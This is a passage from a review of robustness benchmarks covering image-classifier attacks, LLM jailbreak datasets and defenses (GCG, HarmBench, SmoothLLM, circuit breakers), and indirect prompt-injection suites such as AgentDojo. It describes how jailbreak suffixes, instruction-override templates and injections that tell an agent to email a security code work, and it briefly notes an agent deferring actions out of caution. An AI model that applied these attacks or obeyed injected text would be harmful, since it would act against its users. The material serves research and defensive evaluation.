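But most of the effort went into classifying small images. When Croce and colleagues counted RobustBench's entries, 114 of 127 used CIFAR images, which are 32 pixels wide, and the other 13 used ImageNet. Half of all entries were in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, where the top twenty now all use versions of one network design, the WideResNet. Croce and colleagues noted that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data. The current leader added 300 million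 synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

RobustBench probably reinforced this concentration, but it's hard to say by how much. Adversarial training was already the main defense that had held up against attacks in 2018, and small images keep its heavy computation manageable. The entry rules also excluded some competing defenses, which partly explains its dominance of the leaderboard. Researchers continued to work on excluded approaches, including DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each image before it is classified.

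Evidence is mixed on whether the gains carry over to other problems. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy under attack also tended to do better on corrupted or newly collected images. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training does not transfer between threat models and scales poorly to larger networks. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues had made a narrower case for studying small changes. They argued that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, but that success against small changes doesn't imply success elsewhere.

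### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argued that AutoAttack changes images so much that a real system could reject them. They attacked a WideResNet that had no special training, then tried to detect the altered images. Their detector measures how strongly each spatial frequency appears in an image and passes the results to a random forest.

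AutoAttack fooled the unprotected CIFAR-10 network every time, but the detector caught all of its images. The detector missed 43% of the images from the Carlini-Wagner attack and 53% of those from DeepFool, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the network. AutoAttack was easier to detect in larger images. On ImageNet, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at a width of 32 pixels and 4% at 64. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that an unrealistically strong benchmark might hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

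This argument is weak because the attack was not optimized to evade the detector. AutoAttack searches for any change within the limit that causes a mistake, whether or not the change is conspicuous. An attacker who knew about the detector would have reason to make the changes inconspicuous.

Tramèr and colleagues had already broken a detector with the same problem. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks how much the network's scores change. Ordinary images usually pass. The detector catches PGD's images because the network is abnormally confident about them, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's images because they are so close to a class boundary that noise pushes them across it. The designers also tried PGD with averaging over the noise, but the network was still too confident about the resulting images. They reported detecting 71% of attacks.

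Tramèr and colleagues altered each attacked image until its raw scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and every attacked image still fooled the classifier.

A detector like the one from Lorenz and colleagues might still stop people who run public attack code unchanged, but RobustBench assumes that the attacker knows the whole model. The researchers' doubts about small images are harder to dismiss, although they measured how easily attacks can be detected, not whether training methods that work on CIFAR-10 also work on larger images.

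### Gains that disappeared under tailored attacks

Some entries on RobustBench did well against AutoAttack but worse against attacks later designed for them. Three of these entries add a component to a network already on the leaderboard, so we can compare their results with the original network's.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest known attack |
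|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on a 2023 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on the current leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |

The stable neural ODE is meant to make small disturbances die out inside the network. Attackers bypassed it with images made to fool the original network. MeanSparse simplifies a trained network's internal features. Using a technique from 2018, attackers replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. All three improvements disappeared. The components may not have done any harm, since the original networks may not have faced equally strong attacks.

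This can happen even if the developers didn't set out to beat AutoAttack. If they try many variations and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score, they will sometimes keep one that merely makes the attack less effective. Adaptive attacks lowered accuracy by only two to seven points here, whereas in 2018 they often reduced a defense's accuracy to zero. The losses were probably smaller because these components were added to networks with real robustness.

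Finding such attacks still takes expert work. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. Their argument is convincing for a fixed program like AutoAttack, since a developer can always build a defense that it can't break, but weaker for a tool that can read a defense's code and devise a new attack. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well language-model agents can do this against published defenses without human help.

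In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al.) still used AutoAttack as a main test. The paper presents a network built from coupled oscillators and reports 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, compared with 71.3% for DiffPure. That is also higher than the RobustBench record, but the leaderboard excludes randomized networks and uses a different version of the test, so the paper cites its figures only for context. The network needs no adversarial examples during training, so the method takes much less computation, but it classifies ordinary images less accurately than large adversarially trained networks do.

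Their other tests were PGD, Square Attack, images made to fool a different network, and random noise. For the randomized network, AutoAttack and PGD averaged the gradient over several random starting states. Parametric noise injection had failed against attacks that took this precaution. The noise-based detector had also withstood an attack that averaged over its randomness, but it failed when Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective.

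## 2023 to 2026: jailbreak datasets and the defenses built against them

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and until 2023 most people wrote jailbreaks, the prompts that get past those refusals, by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They released the code for their attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and AdvBench, a list of harmful requests to try it on. Researchers attacking image classifiers could use shared sets of photographs, but existing attack benchmarks for language models covered other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, so the group had to supply the test as well as the attack.

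### What GCG optimizes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GCG leaves the harmful request x unchanged and adds a suffix s, usually of 20 tokens. It looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with t, a phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request:

minimize over s: −log p(t | x, s)

A model that begins by agreeing tends to comply. The opening phrase has to repeat the request, because otherwise a suffix could get the model to agree by changing the subject to something harmless.

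GCG swaps whole tokens because a token, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed slightly. At each step it uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for every position in the suffix, tries 512 random swaps from those lists, and keeps the best one. Over 500 steps it tries 256,000 suffixes. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out that nothing in the formula rewards readable text. The winning suffix therefore usually looks like random words and punctuation.

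GCG needs white-box access to compute gradients, but Zou and colleagues also optimized suffixes against several open models at once and tried them on commercial models. They reported an ASR of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of their suffixes worked.

### A small list in wide use

AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and a separate list of harmful instructions. Later papers mostly used the instructions. Zou and colleagues report 500 of them, but *SEMA* (2026) notes that the released file has 520. Zou and colleagues counted an instruction as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry it out, and acknowledged that deciding this might take human judgment. Researchers usually automated the decision with string matching, which counts every answer as a success unless it contains a stock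 refusal phrase.

Within months, other researchers were using both GCG and AdvBench. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists five papers published since GCG that compared a new attack with it. Three of the five tested on AdvBench or a subset of 50 requests. The subset was used to test PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, and TAP, which explores several lines of rewriting at once. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) uses the same 50 requests, partly because running GCG on all of AdvBench would have cost too much. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) describes AdvBench as the most widely used set of malicious instructions. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) calls it a "de facto standard benchmark" and justifies choosing it on the grounds that other recent studies had used it or something very similar.

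Many of the 520 requests in AdvBench, which a language model wrote, repeat one another. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct requests after merging those that asked for the same thing, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 ask how to make a bomb. If different wordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, an attack success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, three times the 2.2 points that 520 separate requests would give.

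Duplicates also make it hard to hold out data. Zou and colleagues tested a suffix on 100 requests they had not used to build it, but the list doesn't contain 100 different requests. *SEMA* and *Jailbreak Mimicry* each trained an attacking model on part of AdvBench and kept the rest for testing, so the test requests probably included many reworded versions of requests the model had trained on. Most of *SEMA*'s tables even include the training requests, to match how earlier papers reported results.

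The requests are also easy in other ways. A member of Mazeika's team picked 20 at random and found answers to half of them in a ten-minute Google search. *Behind the Mask* (2025) argues that most AdvBench requests are openly harmful, while a real attacker might present the same request as an innocent engineering problem.

### Perplexity filters

Some of the first defenses looked for gibberish. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable the n tokens of a prompt are:

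perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 50, the prompt's perplexity is 50, and if it gives every token 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests two perplexity filters. One scores the whole prompt, and the other scores it in short windows, which makes it harder to hide a short string of nonsense in a long text. GCG's success rate dropped because suffixes that both worked and had low perplexity were hard to find. When the attacker added low perplexity to the objective, the suffixes almost always passed the first filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The filters sometimes flagged harmless prompts too.

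A month later, *AutoDAN* (2023) introduced an attack that searches for readable suffixes. The suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, so they were more predictable than the text a perplexity filter was supposed to let through. A filter would have had to reject more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack success rate below 60%.

Perplexity filters detect the improbable text that GCG's search happens to produce, but a harmful request can be written in ordinary language. People were already sharing readable handwritten jailbreaks before GCG existed, so the filters never covered the most common attacks. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in prompt injection tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one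 that produces readable text.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (2023) relies on another property of GCG's suffixes, their fragility. Inserting random characters amounting to 10% of a suffix, or replacing a block of that size, reduced the suffixes' ASR on AdvBench to below 1%. The defense therefore makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and sends them all to the model. It then checks whether most of the answers comply or refuse, and returns one from the majority.

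The vote magnifies the difference between fragile and sturdy attacks. Suppose an attack needs to succeed on at least six of ten independent copies. If it has a 20% chance of surviving the typos in each copy, it wins the vote only 0.6% of the time, but with an 80% chance it wins 97% of the time. A readable prompt is more likely to be sturdy, because a model can usually make sense of a few misspelled words. The defense also takes a lot of compute because, as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) notes, the model has to generate an answer for every copy.

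*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested both defenses, and a third called erase-and-check, against several kinds of attack. The table gives the ASR in percent on Vicuna, an open chat model. The random-search attack combines a handwritten template with an automatically chosen suffix.

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
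| GCG | 80 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| PAIR | 69 | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| Handwritten template | 90 | 90 | 73 | 1 |
| Template with random search | 89 | 88 | 68 | 24 |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM stopped nearly all GCG attacks but were much less effective against the other three attacks. Chao and colleagues had prepared these static attacks against the undefended model, so the defenses failed without anyone trying to get around them.

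SmoothLLM's results depended on the model. It reduced the random-search attack's success rate from 90% to 0% on Llama 2 and from 93% to 4% on GPT-3.5, but only from 78% to 56% on GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) says that changing characters gives moderate protection against PAIR but reduces the quality of ordinary answers too much. It proposes changing the wording while preserving the meaning.

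Erase-and-check was designed to stop adversarial suffixes, but it can also stop other attacks. It deletes tokens from the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Chao and colleagues let it delete up to 20 tokens, the usual length of a GCG suffix. On Vicuna, it did better than the other two defenses against every attack except GCG, probably because its safety filter responds to the content of the request. Still, the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) lists all three defenses under "Against Adversarial Suffixes", a category that exists largely because of GCG.

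### Three benchmarks of 2024

By early 2024, papers on automated attacks used at least nine different test procedures, according to Mazeika and colleagues. The papers often used different limits on how many tokens a model wrote before its answer was judged, which could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and supplies the requests, the code for 18 attack methods and a grader, a program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. This makes it the closest equivalent to CleverHans for language models.

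HarmBench has 510 requests. Of these, 200 are modeled on AdvBench and similar lists, 100 are for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 are "contextual", meaning they refer to supporting material such as a profile of the person to deceive. The contextual requests address the complaint that a search engine is just as useful to an attacker. A ten-minute search was enough to answer half of a sample of AdvBench requests, but none of the contextual ones. Mazeika and colleagues ask researchers not to tune their methods on the 410 test requests, but nobody can enforce this because the requests are public.

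JailbreakBench was a response to results that nobody could reproduce, because researchers withheld their prompts or tested commercial models that later changed. It stores each attack's prompts and the model's answers. It has 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new, and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Its leaderboard uses RobustBench's code. Chao and colleagues chose not to standardize the attacks because each defense needs its own adaptive attack, and they warn that the stored prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. However, the stored prompts are also the easiest test to run, and researchers who use nothing else have tested their defense only against a static attack.

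Llama 2 resisted most of the attacks, but with no added defense it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's apparent robustness therefore comes from refusing too much, which an ASR doesn't measure.

StrongREJECT, the benchmark from Souly and colleagues, addresses exaggerated success. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 requests in six categories, all with answers that a person can check, and a grader that scores how useful each answer is:

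score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees enthusiastically but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

### How the grader changes the result

All three groups compared automatic graders with human judgments. The first two columns of figures show how often each grader agreed with people. The last column shows how much higher the grader's average score was than people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

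| Grader | Agreement, HarmBench | Agreement, JailbreakBench | Overestimate, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching for refusals | 69.9% | 56.0% | 0.484 |
| Language model with PAIR's grading instructions | 88.4% | 90.3% | 0.152 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 93.2% | 78.3% | 0.013 |

Of these three graders, string matching did worst in every comparison. On GPT-3.5, its ranking of 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highly tended to be the ones people found less harmful. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks that made models less likely to refuse also tended to make their answers worse. They confirmed this pattern by using the same jailbreaks on a model with its safety training removed and on harmless exam questions. A grader that looks only for refusals gives these attacks high scores even when the answers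 are poor.

HarmBench's classifier did best on its own developers' data but fell to 78.3% on JailbreakBench's, largely because it flagged harmless answers. The benchmarks also define success differently. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the model's code contains errors, so that incompetence doesn't make a model look safe. StrongREJECT measures how much an attacker would gain. Both definitions are reasonable, but their scores aren't interchangeable.

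Reported results for GCG on the smallest Llama 2 chat model differ widely. Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 56% when they optimized a separate suffix for each request. HarmBench reports 34.5% on its standard requests. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues report 3%, and they attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter grader.

Researchers were slow to adopt better graders. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that keyword matching was still the most common grading method. They wrote a checklist for each of 200 requests, listing the facts and steps a harmful answer would need. Earlier papers had reported ASRs above 90% for some of the attacks the team tested, but the best attack scored about 30%. Misjudged answers explain only part of this drop, since Huang and colleagues also changed most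 of the requests and gave partial credit where earlier papers had counted full successes.

### A defense trained on GCG

HarmBench also provides one of the most direct tests of whether training against a known attack can make a defense narrower. Mazeika and colleagues, who included Zou and Wang from the GCG paper, built a defense called R2D2 by training a model against GCG, much as Mądry and colleagues had used adversarial training for images. They chose GCG because they considered it the most effective attack on robust models. GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt, which is too slow to start from scratch at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts. At each of 500 training steps, they improved eight of these prompts with five steps of GCG, then trained the model to make the agreeing phrase less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.

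The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr, which shares R2D2's base model and was trained similarly but without safety training, and with the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The figures are attack success rates (ASR), in percent, over HarmBench's 400 text requests.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt, an earlier suffix attack | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
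| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Prompts another model writes without feedback | 60.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Prompts another model writes from promising examples | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 cut GCG's success rate by 92% but TAP's by only 9%. If HarmBench had included only suffix attacks, R2D2 would have looked much safer than Llama 2. But PAIR and TAP succeeded five to seven times as often against R2D2 as against Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that robust defenses may need training against several kinds of attack.

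The training helped against every attack in the table, and it reduced the success of handwritten jailbreaks by 79% even though they look nothing like GCG's suffixes. R2D2 was weak mainly against attacks in which another model writes the prompt and uses feedback to improve it. Its refusals were also narrow in that, with no attack, it complied with 1% of the standard requests but 48% of the contextual ones. It scored slightly lower than a comparable model on a test of conversation and general knowledge, 6.0 against 6.5.

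This narrowing came from the attack that the developers trained on. The benchmark revealed it, because it included many attacks of other kinds.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defense that depends less on the form of the attack. As a language model processes text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. The developers train the model so that these representations change direction when it starts to produce harmful content, which disrupts the answer. They also train it to keep its usual representations in other cases, including when it refuses. Leaving refusals out of this second part of the training made the model more robust but less capable.

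To check whether the training had worked, the developers gave the model the start of a harmful answer and measured the cosine of the angle between its representations and those of the original model. The cosine is 1 if the representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They also compared the method with a probe that reads the representations without changing them and stops the model if it detects signs of harm.

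A circuit breaker can work against an attack its developers have never seen, as long as the model's internal state reflects that its answer is becoming harmful. But the harmful examples in its training data determine which requests trigger it, so it could cover only a narrow range of harms. Its first evaluation also included attackers who could make unlimited direct changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. The developers reported high robustness even to these attackers, but *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached an ASR of 100% after a few simple changes to the attack. Someone who can only type prompts can't change those numbers directly, so this result doesn't show that the defense fails in ordinary use.

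Circuit breakers also complicate grading. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), they make a model respond to unsafe content with improbable, meaningless text. String matching would count this text as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

### When two success rates can be compared

Many papers assume that a shared benchmark makes their results comparable. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026), for example, gives this as a reason for using HarmBench and JailbreakBench. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

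One of their examples is an attack that leaves the prompt alone and varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Its developers reported an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But they had sampled one answer per request for GCG and 392 for their own attack, from which they judged only the most promising. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is:

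1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 1% and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%, so an attack that rarely works on a single try can appear to work almost every time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then put each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes its answers very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison on the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about 50 tries each, though with a different grader. Some requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and their inclusion probably raised both figures.

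A grader's mistakes can also create a difference between equally safe models. If a fraction α of attacks truly succeed, and the grader flags a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, the expected result is:

measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. On the first, the grader catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both models, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal why the measured rates differ. A defense that changes the style of a model's answers can also shift the grader's error rates.

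Recent tests suggest that such grading errors are large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a specialized classifier with three general language models used as graders. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, while the general models caught between 6% and 65%. Counting false alarms, the classifier would give an attack success rate roughly 15 times that of the least sensitive model on the same answers. Adding harmless-looking text around a harmful answer changed the general models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. The best graders of 2024 had agreed with people about 90% of the time, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders did no better than chance on average when tested on attacks and models different from those used to develop them. The paper attributes some reported gains in attack success to grading errors.

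Some researchers now report several measures. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) combines 1,883 requests from five lists and calculates the ASR in four ways. But papers that name the same benchmark may still run different tests. *SEMA*, following earlier work, leaves out HarmBench's copyright and contextual requests, which the benchmark's developers had added to make the test harder to answer with a search engine. The remaining requests are modeled on AdvBench and similar lists.

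### Whether the lists still separate models

Researchers kept using the 2023 and 2024 lists to test much newer systems. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) tests GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 100 AdvBench requests, but adds 100 from a newer list about chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, topics on which leading models are more cautious. *DARWIN* (2026) uses AdvBench and HarmBench to test GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

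Direct requests for harmful content now reveal little about how leading models differ. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with none of the direct requests and Qwen3-max with 0.33%, though DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale complied with 11.67%. Jailbreaks raised Qwen3-max's rate to 11.07%, while the rates for Claude models stayed negligible.

By contrast, *ECHO* (October 2026) reports an attack success rate at or near 100% on two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for HarmBench's cybercrime and chemical and biological requests. Once an attack succeeds almost every time, researchers can't use these requests to tell whether a later attack is better.

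Newer models still fail under sustained attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), automated attacks drew 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, counting only answers that at least four of five grading models rated harmful. Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, about twice as many as Fable 5, although the researchers used only half as many families of attack on it.

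## 2023 to 2026: prompt injection suites and the scores defenses reached on them

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI assistant will read, instead of talking to the assistant directly. For example, the owner of a web page with a bread recipe might add a line telling any AI that reads it to finish with a poem about butter. If a user asks an assistant to summarize the page and the summary ends with a poem, the attack has succeeded. Such attacks work because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stretch of text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

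Many assistants can send email or pay bills. A request to pay a bill is ordinary, and it becomes an attack only if a stranger wrote it instead of the user. A defense that checks text for harmful content, as erase-and-check did against jailbreaks, would therefore miss many prompt injections.

### The early suites

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, released five attack templates under the name Open-Prompt-Injection. The simplest adds the attacker's task to the end of the data. Three others precede that task with a special character such as a line break, a statement that earlier instructions no longer apply, or a fake answer that makes the user's task look finished. The fifth combines all three. Seven ordinary language tasks, including spam detection and grammar correction, serve both as the user's task and as the attacker's.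 The suite measures how closely a model's output under attack matches what it would write if given the attacker's task directly. For the combined template, the average match over ten models was 78%.

Liu and colleagues also tested ten defenses, several of which, such as perplexity filters and paraphrasing, came from work on jailbreaks. They found none sufficient and asked developers of future defenses to test against at least these five attacks. Their suite gives the model no tools, so a successful attack only changes what the model writes.

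*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that is closer to real products. The model answers questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, or summarizes news articles, and the attacker's instruction sits at the beginning, middle or end of the text. The test set's 86,250 prompts combine only 125 attacker instructions with 400 texts. GPT-4 followed the injected instruction in 31% of cases, compared with an average of 12% across 25 models. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because they follow instructions better.

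Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, to ignore instructions in outside text, which they enclosed between two new markers. The best versions reduced the ASR from 12.4% to 0.5% on the smaller model and from 15.3% to 0.5% on the larger one. The test used types of attack left out of the training, so the models had learned more than a list of instructions. Still, the training and test prompts came from the same five tasks, with injections in the same three positions. The paper's threat model lets attackers optimize their instructions, but the data set contains only fixed ones. Yi and colleagues warned developers not to rely on these defenses without further testing. BIPIA has no tools either. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) is one of the later papers that used it to test a detector, in this case one trained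 on unrelated data.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests to agents that use tools. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Some attacks aim at direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and others at stealing private data. The tools are simulated. Each test starts as if the agent had already called the right tool, gives it a prepared result containing the attacker's instruction, and checks whether it obeys. An agent built on GPT-4 obeyed in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a fixed, emphatic sentence came before the instruction.

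Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could easily filter out a fixed sentence and that real attackers might hide their instructions among ordinary text. InjecAgent also doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests ten agents built for jobs such as system administration and online retail. Its indirect injections reuse the five templates from Liu and colleagues, and it also covers several other kinds of attack. The attacker may also add tools to the agent's toolkit, for example through a third-party platform. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tools, and the user's task counts as complete if the agent calls all the required tools. Neither score depends on what the agent does with them. Averaged over 13 models, indirect injections succeeded about 28% of the time, and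 the best of three simple defenses lowered this by only three percentage points.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs the agent in a simulated environment that changes as the agent acts. Edoardo Debenedetti had previously worked on RobustBench and JailbreakBench, and his coauthor Florian Tramèr had worked on the 2020 study that broke thirteen image defenses.

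AgentDojo has four environments, each with its own tools, which are functions that read or change simulated data such as an inbox or a bank account. Within each environment, it pairs every user task (a request in plain language) with every injection task (the attacker's goal), and each pair is one security case.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
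| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one AgentDojo case, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address. The environment contains placeholders for the attacker's text in places that an outsider could realistically control. AgentDojo also stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, which helps place the attack where the agent will read it. The agent has to choose the tools itself, and some tasks take as many as 18 calls.

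Ordinary code checks the result by inspecting the agent's answer and the final state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. Using code avoids the grading errors that made jailbreak scores hard to compare, although the code can contain mistakes too.

AgentDojo reports benign utility over the 97 user tasks and ASR over the 629 security cases. It also reports utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. ASR and utility under attack don't have to add up to 100%. For example, an agent that stops working whenever it sees suspicious text completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's, so it scores zero on both. Researchers who run several attacks can score each case using the attack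 that works best on it, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for images.

In the first tests, the most successful attack presented the attacker's task as an important message that the agent had to handle before anything else. It addressed the model and the user by name and succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o. Using the wrong model's name cut this to 23.7%. This sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust a low attack success rate on any one template.

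### A framework that researchers used as a fixed test

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks" because it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. Tramèr and others had made the same argument about image classifiers. Researchers can add a new attack to AgentDojo by writing one function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text for each placeholder. Debenedetti and colleagues expected others to contribute stronger attacks along with new defenses.

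Others did contribute defenses, but they usually tested them against existing attacks. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the four attack templates that come with AgentDojo for its main comparison. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses one of AgentDojo's templates for its main results on that benchmark. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defense based on visual rendering, and its static evaluation uses seven fixed templates on 130 pairs of tasks, for 910 trials per model. *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that optimizes its injections, argues that the protection reported for most injection defenses is partly an artifact of testing against fixed text.

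Researchers often use several suites together. *CommandSans* (2025) reports scores on AgentDojo, BIPIA, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and a fifth benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026) combines AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a newer suite with longer tasks. But a combination is less varied than it seems if the suites contain similar templates, as Agent Security Bench and Open-Prompt-Injection do.

*PromptArmor* and *Render Before Reading* also report separate adaptive attacks, so testing only against fixed attacks was less common than it had been for image classifiers in 2017.

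Newer models have made the fixed templates less informative. *Render Before Reading* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default instructions. The researchers inspected the records and found that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked details, so the score partly reflected its reluctance to act. They then told the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification.

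### What the defenses do

The table shows the results, in percent, that two papers report for several defenses. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of AgentDojo's four templates worked. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used GPT-4o and only the "important message" template, and they took MELON's figures from the MELON paper.

| Defense | ASR, GPT-4.1 | Utility under attack, GPT-4.1 | ASR, GPT-4o | Utility under attack, GPT-4o |
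|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Marking the data | 51.5 | 67.5 | 41.7 | 55.6 |
| Repeating the request | 29.9 | 76.4 | 27.8 | 67.3 |
| Trained classifier (ProtectAI) | 18.9 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 21.1 |
| DataSentinel | 38.6 | 46.4 | – | – |
| Tool filter | 0.8 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 56.3 |
| MELON | 3.2 | 58.6 | 1.0 | 32.9 |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1) | 0.0 | 72.0 | – | – |

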